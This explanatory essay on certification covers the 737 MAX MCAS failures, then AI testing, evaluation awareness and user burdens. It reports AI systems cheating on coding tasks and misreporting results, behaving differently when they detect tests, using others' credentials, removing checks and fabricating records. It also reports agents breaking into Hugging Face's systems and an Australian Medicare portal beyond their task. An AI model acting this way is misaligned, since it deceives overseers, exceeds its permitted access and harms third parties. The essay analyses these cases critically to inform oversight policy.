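Delegation makes practical sense because manufacturers know their aircraft better than anyone else. View from the Wing reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The FAA would need a far larger staff to repeat all of Boeing's work, and most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate.

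### How the documents fell behind the aircraft

Boeing revised the requirements for MCAS several times. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its safety assessment after Revision C, because the company considered high speed the critical case.

Boeing's analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it didn't revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, it never examined what MCAS would do after a single false reading, which is much more likely than two simultaneous failures.

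The FAA had little chance of noticing these gaps. According to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, two lines in the 482 slides of a May 2012 briefing mentioned MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing didn't submit certification documents on the changes that made MCAS more powerful, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The descriptions the FAA did receive were scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the older 737.

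Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but that certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general they did not. The FAA first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash. According to The Columbian, several FAA engineers said this was the first time anyone had given them a full account of the system.

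Pilots knew even less, because Boeing removed information about MCAS from a draft of their operating manual in early 2016, at around the time of Revision D. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process for getting specialists in safety, operations and human factors to agree to the removal. The FAA approves a separate manual but not this one, and its own guidance had allowed Boeing to put most operating procedures in the unapproved manual.

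The omission also affected training, because the FAA board that assesses training needs wasn't fully aware of MCAS and so couldn't judge what pilots needed to learn about it. Separately, the FAA had asked whether the many small differences between the old and new aircraft might together require more than "level B" training, which pilots can do without a simulator. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for this and that FAA guidance didn't require anyone to consider cumulative effects. The FAA accepted the answer in January 2016.

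Boeing was thus counting on pilots to react within seconds to a malfunction in a system that it had taken out of their manual.

### The two crashes

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts both crashes, using the Indonesian investigators' final report and an interim report from Ethiopia. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the stabiliser or its power switches.

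The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and his first officer for more than 4,200. But alarms were sounding throughout, and they didn't know how the previous crew had solved the problem.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died.

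Other things went wrong. Indonesian investigators found that photographs offered as proof of the Lion Air sensor repair showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the American company that had rebuilt the sensor. But sensors sometimes fail and maintenance is sometimes poor, so the design should have allowed for both.

The FAA also had a chance to prevent the second crash. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for handling unwanted stabiliser movement. The following month, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 accidents over its lifetime without a fix to MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, and grounded it only after the Ethiopian crash.

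### What the inquiries found

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. The senior Republicans on the committee and its aviation panel were milder in their statement on the inspector general's timeline, published by AJOT. They said that the FAA had followed its process and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation.

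A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General gave each side some support. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

The case is more troubling for certification because both organisations had followed the process. If Boeing had broken the rules, stricter enforcement might have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that as systems become more complex, complying with every rule doesn't guarantee safety, because the rules can't cover every interaction. The inspector general also found that FAA guidance did not adequately address adding new technology to existing aircraft models.

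Several inquiries looked at pressure on the unit's members. The House committee examined a 2016 survey on the subject, and the international panel found signs of undue pressure. In 2021, the FAA surveyed members itself, and 35% raised concerns about conflicts of interest or lack of independence (Levin, *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*). The survey covered only 32 of roughly 1,400 members (Fox Business, *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*), so 35% is about 11 people. Even if the FAA chose them at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about a fifth of members, or 280 people, to a half.

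Some of the pressure came from engineers who wanted to stay on schedule rather than from direct orders. One member of the unit told the FAA, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." In a letter quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), the acting head of the FAA's oversight office wrote that the unit's structure gave Boeing a strong influence over how members were appointed and managed, which provided "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence."

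### The repair

Boeing changed MCAS so that it would no longer activate repeatedly, and made extensive changes to the flight-control computer. An independent team of experts evaluated the redesign, according to FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). But a Senate Commerce Committee staff report found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing's assumption about pilot reaction time was one of those that had failed in the crashes. The MAX returned to service in November 2020.

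The same year, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which, among other things, allowed the FAA to impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members (Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million, a small sum for a company of its size, to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reported that the FAA also began renewing the unit's authority for three years instead of the usual five.

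The FAA never took away all of Boeing's delegated authority, but it did take over issuing the final airworthiness certificate, which confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The table shows who has issued this certificate for new aircraft.

| Period | 737 MAX | 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2019 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |
| November 2019 to February 2022 | FAA | Boeing's unit |
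| February 2022 to September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |

FAA officials tried to return this authority in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 was based on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the plan stalled.

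FAA inspectors had signed the certificate for every new MAX since 2019, so one of them presumably signed this aircraft's. Independent sign-off at the end of production is therefore a weak safeguard against faults that arise earlier and are hard to see in a finished aircraft. An expert panel commissioned by the FAA reported in the same period that some unit members feared retaliation for speaking up (AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*). In a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to a memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

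The alternating weeks were a better test than three inspections. The FAA (2026) said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" over eight months whether Boeing or FAA inspectors issued the certificates. This is some evidence that Boeing's unit had become as strict as the FAA, though the announcement gave no figures and Boeing knew the FAA was watching. The FAA will continue to inspect and audit production (FAA, 2026; Walsh, 2026).

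However, the comparison concerned how well Boeing builds aircraft to an approved design. The problem with MCAS was its design, and the July decision doesn't let Boeing approve the designs of the next two models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. The Department of Transportation OIG website still lists two of the 2021 audit's 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft, and the other is to improve the procedures of the FAA group that assesses training needs.

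### Delegation in general or delegation at Boeing

This history can be read as a failure of delegation, because the people making findings for the FAA depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers, and the FAA had too few engineers to know what they were missing. It can also be read as a failure of one company's delegation within a system that remains very safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a worldwide five-year average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in more than ten years.

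This record supports delegation less than it seems to, because even a lax certifier will have a good record when most designs are sound. Trained crews, careful maintenance and air traffic control also prevent crashes. Some of Boeing's arrangements were unusual, which is better evidence for the second reading. The panel didn't study other companies' units thoroughly, but letting a unit accept certification plans did not appear to be common.

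Neither reading explains everything. The assumption about reaction times came from FAA guidance, so FAA engineers working alone might have accepted it too. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, but the colleagues who needed that information didn't get it. The FAA, not Boeing's unit, left the MAX in service after the first crash.

The most convincing explanation is that the FAA delegated decisions about MCAS before it understood the system well enough to know which ones to keep for itself. Delegation can work if the regulator sees new features early, hears about later changes and repeats some of the work itself. The Gujarat experiment suggests that these checks matter even when outsiders do the auditing. But Boeing's conflict of interest was structural, so a better company culture would not have removed it.

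### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers that test their own systems face several of the same problems. They know far more about their products than any outside assessor, and their testers work for a company that wants to release on time. An outside evaluator stationed at an AI company would not be paid by it but would still rely on its engineers to point out what had changed.

Assessing an early version is almost exactly as dangerous for AI. An AI developer might run its safety tests and then retrain the model or connect it to new tools before release. If the developer also decides whether a change is important enough to report, it can make Boeing's mistake without intending to deceive anyone. An assessor can guard against this by checking whether the released version is the one the developer tested, and repeating some tests if it isn't.

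Developers also rely on people to catch errors, as Boeing relied on pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers justify the reaction times they assume, taking into account everything else happening in the cockpit. A developer who relies on doctors to catch an eye tool's mistakes could likewise be required to measure how many they catch on a normal working day. Relying on users to catch errors deserves even less confidence when the user is a patient at home, since it failed with pilots, who train for emergencies and had a procedure that could stop MCAS.

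Other features of aviation have no close equivalent in AI. Boeing's unit members have a legal duty to act for the FAA. Staff who carry out the EU AI Act's internal control procedure act only for their employer, and no regulator decides beforehand which findings it will make itself. Aviation also has decades of detailed standards, including numerical limits on how often a dangerous failure may occur. Critics could challenge Boeing's calculation partly because they could compare it with an agreed target, but there is no such target for how often a chatbot may tell someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

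Airliners and chatbots differ most in what happens after a failure. An airliner crash is impossible to miss, and investigators can reconstruct the flight from recorded data and publish their findings. Those data helped them recognise the same fault in two crashes on different continents within months of each other. If a chatbot gave the same dangerous advice to two people in different cities, their families would probably never learn of each other, and nobody would be obliged to investigate. Without the crash investigations and the inquiries that followed, the public might never have learned that Boeing's safety assessment stopped at Revision C.

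## Can general-purpose AI be tested well enough to certify?

A certificate needs a defined use, a test that resembles that use, and a product that stays the same long enough for the result to apply. Everyone agreed on what MCAS was for, but Boeing's safety assessment described an outdated version of it. The eye tool comes close to meeting all three conditions, since it reads one kind of image and a clinic can find out when the software changes. A general-purpose system such as the woman's chatbot falls short on all three. Critics conclude that a certificate for such a product would mean little. Defenders of certification reply that certifiers can assess particular uses, or something other than the model itself.

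### Questions without a boundary

People can ask a chatbot anything, so its test score depends on which questions the tester chooses. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 99% of questions about medicine leaflets and 80% of questions about symptoms. If 90% of the test questions are about leaflets, it scores about 97%. But if users ask about leaflets and symptoms equally often, it answers only about 90% of their questions correctly. Only the developer knows the real mix of questions, which can change.

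Tests that use single questions are also poor at predicting how a system will behave in a long conversation. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research in which systems that seemed safe when tested on single questions failed in longer exchanges, because risk built up through steps that each seemed harmless. A chatbot might give good advice about chest pain at first but back down after the woman insists several times that she only pulled a muscle.

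Many testers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, but the scoring can be wrong. Suppose the answer key marks right answers wrong on 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. A model that errs on one question in ten will show about 100 real failures and nearly 20 false ones, but a model that errs once in 1,000 will show about one real failure and 20 false ones. Scoring errors that hardly matter when testers compare mediocre models can therefore outnumber the rare failures that a certifier most needs to count.

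Flawed scoring can also hide failures. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of whether Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. Peralice first assumed that the automatic graders had wrongly flagged honest solutions, but then found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. On a task from a public benchmark with known flaws, the model also did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured.

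### A product that keeps changing

Developers update models often, and a chatbot's behavior can also change while its model stays the same. Most products add a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on the company's own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with using no system prompt. A certificate based on tests of that website would therefore not cover another company's app that uses the same model with different instructions.

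Tools and memory add more variation. If a chatbot can search the web, its answers depend on what it finds, and one that remembers past conversations may treat each user differently. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that such a system may store something false and later use it as reliable knowledge. A certifier could test a fresh copy thoroughly and still miss this problem, because it appears only after weeks of use.

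### When a model detects the test

Even a well-chosen test of the right version will give misleading results if the model behaves differently during tests than in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness."

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models would recognise tests unprompted, assuming that the models answered honestly.

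A model can detect a test without any sign of this in its output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. A simple measure of internal activity separated tests from real conversations in every model, with a best score above 0.7. But when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of their outputs showed no sign of test awareness. A certifier who reads only a model's written reasoning could therefore miss most test awareness.

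A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1% in their compliance with requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which saying they were being tested had little effect on how models behaved.

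Some newer models seem more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

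In its own automated audits, Anthropic also found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema's (2026) post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

Models that recognise a test can behave more safely or less safely in it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link this awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. OpenAI found the opposite when it tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with their behaviour in similar situations in its programming tool. The models did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's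 *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

The models' success seems to have depended more on what they identified as the test's purpose than on whether they recognized that it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

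Even a perfect test result is weaker evidence if the chatbot may have recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a chatbot completes 3,000 simulated conversations without a serious failure. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, as long as it behaves the same way in real use. If it recognised 80% of the conversations as tests and was more careful in those, only the other 600 count, and the limit rises to about 1 in 200. If it recognised all of them and was more careful throughout, the test sets no limit on its failure rate in real use.

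Outside evaluators have begun to acknowledge the problem. Heidari and colleagues describe one that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that METR, an independent AI evaluator, no longer considers pre-release capability testing sufficient on its own.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. OpenAI warned that models may detect inconsistencies in simulated tools even when the test uses real conversations. Realistic tests can also be dangerous, because a convincing test of an AI agent may need working tools and network connections. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models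 grow more capable* reports that the agents had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it. A tightly sealed test would have been safer, but the agents could probably have recognised it as a test more easily.

### What institutions can see

Institutions can still learn much more than users can, because a developer can search millions of conversations. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. No single user could have measured a rate that low, but the figure covers only what the monitoring caught.

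Institutions can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to look for faults in its models. According to Infobae, the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but a certifier needs a random sample of real use to estimate how often users will encounter it.

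An evaluator with access to a model's internals can directly test how awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, while results on other evaluations changed little. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly safer than it was, although suppressing those signals may also have impaired its ability to recognise misuse.

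Developers hold most of this evidence. Anthropic ran most of its Opus 5 evaluations itself, and outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute did some testing. An independent certifier would need similar access to logs, past versions and internal signals. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers standardise such access and keep models' reasoning readable by humans.

### How rare a failure testing can rule out

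Even unlimited access wouldn't let a certifier rule out every dangerous failure by testing. The classic argument dates from 1993 and concerns aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time between failures would be:

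10 ÷ −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years

Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

A certifier could try to predict a program's reliability from how much it improved as earlier faults were fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program, whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

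Butler and Finelli allowed one theoretical exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. A program that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. Chatbots fit this exception better than flight controls, since each person asks only a few questions a day and testers can run thousands of conversations at once. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli noted often takes longer than running the program.

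Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to judge each simulated conversation about chest pain, and users have a million real ones a week. The table shows how much work it would take to rule out a given rate of dangerous answers if the doctor finds none.

| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations to judge | Doctor's time | Dangerous answers a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours | 1,000 |
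| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours | 1 |

A certifier could manage the 2,500 hours of marking, but the chatbot might still give 100 people dangerous advice every week. The test in the last row would take one doctor about 125 working years to mark, and the certifier would have to repeat much of the work after a significant update. Another AI model could mark the answers faster, but the certifier would then need to know how many failures that model misses.

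Software engineers disagree about how discouraging such limits are. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For chatbots, the table supports both views. Testing can expose a product that is dangerous once in 1,000 conversations, but it can't show that a product used by millions is almost never dangerous.

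To go further, certifiers need arguments from a system's design. Boeing's redesigned MCAS can no longer activate repeatedly, however often a sensor fails. Engineers can't write such a rule directly into a language model, but they can enforce one outside it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting models propose actions while separate software decides which to allow. A pharmacy's system could reject any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever a chatbot suggested. This works better for actions than for advice, since no simple rule can determine whether a particular patient can safely wait until morning for care.

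A developer might instead add a second AI model to screen the chatbot's answers. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations and the screener misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, dangerous advice reaches a user once in a million conversations. But if both were trained on similar text, they may overlook the same unusual symptom. A screener that misses a tenth of the chatbot's errors would let through one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations, a hundred times the rate under independence. Butler and Finelli criticised the same assumption of independence in aircraft software, because experiments can't confirm it at very low failure rates.

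### What a certifier could certify instead

A certifier could start with one use, such as advising English-speaking adults on whether new chest pain needs urgent care, in one app with a fixed model, system prompt and set of tools. It could then define a dangerous answer, sample real questions and count failures. The FDA's proposed competency assessment for medical AI is a step in this direction. The app would also have to recognise when a conversation leaves the certified use, for example when a user asks whether she can take her husband's heart pills.

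The other proposals don't require anyone to draw such a boundary. One is to certify the developer's safety process, but like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, this doesn't cover how well the product performs. It gives the woman the weakest form of warrant, unless the process includes testing the chatbot's advice on chest pain and stopping a release that fails.

Kasneci and Kasneci would supplement benchmarks with a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for its intended use. It would draw on benchmark results, adversarial tests, evidence about how people use the system, past incidents and a statement of the remaining risks. Li and colleagues would add a measure of how easily the model recognises each test. A safety case makes it easier to find a weak step in the argument, such as a claim that relies on a test the model probably recognised. But the developer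 would usually write the safety case, so it helps the woman only if an independent examiner can check the evidence and block the product.

Monitoring AI after release avoids artificial tests, but the first victims are harmed before the problem is corrected. It also misses outcomes that the logs don't record, such as a heart attack after bad advice, unless somebody reports them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that the EU already requires reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, while the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures.

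Expiry dates limit the damage from updates. In the earlier example, the chance that a strictly certified system was reliable fell from 0.90 to 0.67 after six updates. If the certificate lapsed after two updates, that chance would not fall below about 0.82 while the certificate was valid. Major changes should also trigger a retest, because a developer can replace the model the day after certification.

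A certificate gives an ordinary user the most warrant when it covers a narrow use, lapses when the product changes, and can be revoked if monitoring finds problems. She could rely on a chest-pain app with such a certificate because someone had measured how often its advice was dangerous and would withdraw the certificate if the advice got worse. A general chatbot could have a good safety case and a well-run developer without giving her comparable grounds for acting on its advice about her heart.

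## Which burdens users can carry and which they cannot

Even a certified chest-pain app would leave the woman some decisions, such as whether to mention that she is about to board a flight. Telling her to calibrate her trust hides the differences between at least six tasks: knowing how often the system fails, recognising that a case falls outside the tested use, spotting a wrong output, judging the stakes, watching for changes in performance and guarding against harm to other people. Users can do some of these well and others hardly at all.

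### The tasks inside calibration

A user can't learn the rate of rare, serious failures alone because she would need to check thousands of answers. Detecting drift, a change in that rate, is no easier. Williams notes that a model's performance can change under the same version name, and that an unchanged legal tool goes out of date when the law changes. Suppose a user keeps 20 questions with known answers and asks them every month. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, she still has a 36% chance of seeing no wrong answers that month. An organisation with 500 such questions would see about 25 wrong answers instead of five.

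Recognising that a case falls outside the tested use requires both the tester's knowledge of what the tests covered and the user's knowledge of her own circumstances. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from long ones. Despite her experience with the tool, she may not see that the task has changed. She could notice more easily if the developer stated the limits in terms she recognises, such as a maximum document length.

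Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate four steps in dealing with a wrong output: suspecting the answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully and acting on the result. A user can fail at any of them. They also report that in the trial of 1,298 UK adults described earlier, language models working alone named relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A model's failure rate when tested alone can therefore be far lower than its failure rate when patients use it.

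Users are usually best at judging the stakes, since only the woman knows about her flight. But she may not know that two of her medicines are dangerous together. She also has less reason to be careful when a mistake would harm someone else, who may not know that she used AI.

### When a check is worth making

A user can decide whether to check an output by comparing what the check would save on average with what it would cost. The check pays when:

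p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. The table applies the rule to two possible errors in a legal draft.

| | Fabricated citation | Missing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the check catches it (d) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
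| Loss avoided (L) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average saving (p × d × L) | $95 | $5 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $5 | $500 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

Looking up a citation would be worth the cost even if only one in 100 were fabricated. Searching for a missing authority is expensive and usually fails, because nothing in the draft shows where to look. At this value of d, the search wouldn't be worth the cost even if every draft were missing an authority. With p at 0.1, it would be worth the cost only if the omission cost more than $100,000.

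If the lawyer skips the check, the missing authority still costs her an average of $100 per draft. Assuming she would have found the authority herself, using the tool makes sense only if it saves her more than $100 of work. According to Williams, she could instead decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can verify, redo all the research, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk.

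The rule also leaves out false alarms. Williams cites a 2026 benchmark of AI systems that check legal citations. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but more than half of its warnings were about correct citations. The systems reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. A lawyer who uses such a system has to include the time she spends on false alarms in c.

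She can estimate c from her hourly rate, and she often has some idea of L, but she rarely knows p. If only one citation in 1,000 were fabricated, the same $5 check would save her 95 cents on average. An institution could measure p for each task and publish it with the version tested. Williams warns that testers who see only a commercial tool's output will miss some failures, so their figure for p would be a minimum.

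Users may also misjudge d. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI for programming. Just over half described running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Each account covers a single remembered task, and running a short script may sometimes be enough. Still, a user who feels sure she would catch a mistake may be wrong about d. An institution could measure d by planting errors and counting how many users find, as researchers have done with doctors.

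### Criteria for dividing the work

The rule shows when users can carry the burden themselves. Visible errors make d high, easy checks keep c low, and quick feedback helps a user learn p. If the harm is small and reversible, misjudging any of these values matters little. If the harm also falls only on her, her L includes the whole loss.

Users need protection when failures are rare, delayed or hidden, because they can't learn p. They also need it when failures are severe, because a favorable average does little to help the victim. Harm to others distorts the calculation even when users have perfect information. Suppose a fabricated citation would cost the user $10 and someone else $990. With the other numbers unchanged, the $5 check saves the user an average of 95 cents, so she has no financial reason to make it, although it would save the other person an average of about $94.

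Institutions can also spread the cost of checking for faults. If a million users each spend $5 looking for the same fault, together they spend $5 million. A tester who finds it for $500,000 and gets it fixed spends 50 cents per user.

The table applies the criteria to five cases.

| Case | Can the user find an error? | Harm if she misses it | What she can carry | What others should carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
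| Bilingual user's translated email | Usually, by rereading it | Small, mostly hers and easy to correct | Checking the translation | Little, unless the same fault affects many users |
| Legal citation | A search exposes a fake case, but a misdescribed one takes careful reading | Penalties for the lawyer and possible loss for the client | Looking up and reading each case | Measuring the tool's error rates and penalising careless filings |
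| Patient's drug-interaction question | She can't see an omitted interaction | Possibly severe and delayed | Listing all her medicines | Testing the tool, maintaining its drug data and providing a pharmacist |
| Autonomous eye screening | No, and the disease may go unnoticed for years | Possible permanent loss of sight | Attending follow-up and reporting changes in her sight | Approving the tool, validating it locally and re-examining some cleared patients |
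| Agent with access to accounts | Often only after it has acted | Possibly irreversible, and sometimes someone else's | Choosing which accounts to connect and approving major actions | Limiting its access and payments, keeping logs and compensating victims |

The criteria apply to each use of a product rather than to the product as a whole. A user who speaks only one language can't check the translated email by rereading it, and even a bilingual user needs more protection if the email tells a nurse how much medicine to give. In most of the other cases, the user still has something to contribute. For example, an interaction checker depends on the patient's list of drugs and can't warn her about one she forgot to mention.

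An agent's developer also should not ask the user to approve every action. If the agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes ten seconds, the user will spend about 33 minutes a day on approvals and will probably stop reading the requests. She can carefully review a few irreversible actions. For the rest, her bank could cap payments regardless of what the agent requests.

An easy check doesn't automatically make the user responsible. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though, as Blanchard and colleagues note, the correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website. The passenger had little reason to look for it, because the airline's own chatbot had just answered the question.

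### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which ran without the safeguards typical of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without a private account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

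The direct harm was limited. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The known damage was mostly the intrusion itself and the work of investigating and repairing it. The same behaviour on a system holding medical records could have done much more harm.

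Better interface aids for customers would not have helped, because no customer was involved. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying that the activity took place "during an internal evaluation". Neither the staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, nor the Australians whose health care the statistics described had any warning from the agent or a button to stop it. They could not have calibrated their reliance on the agent, because they weren't relying on it.

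Taking a burden off users protects people only if somebody else is ready to carry it, and here the institutions also did poorly. Services Australia's systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but did not notify the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed the notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

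A certificate required only when a product goes on sale would not have covered this internal agent. In November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Its proposed standards would require companies to maintain security controls during development as well as after release, and to report incidents rapidly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the government's AI Safety Institute would assess models independently. Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its models. The government doesn't expect to introduce the standards in parliament until 2027.

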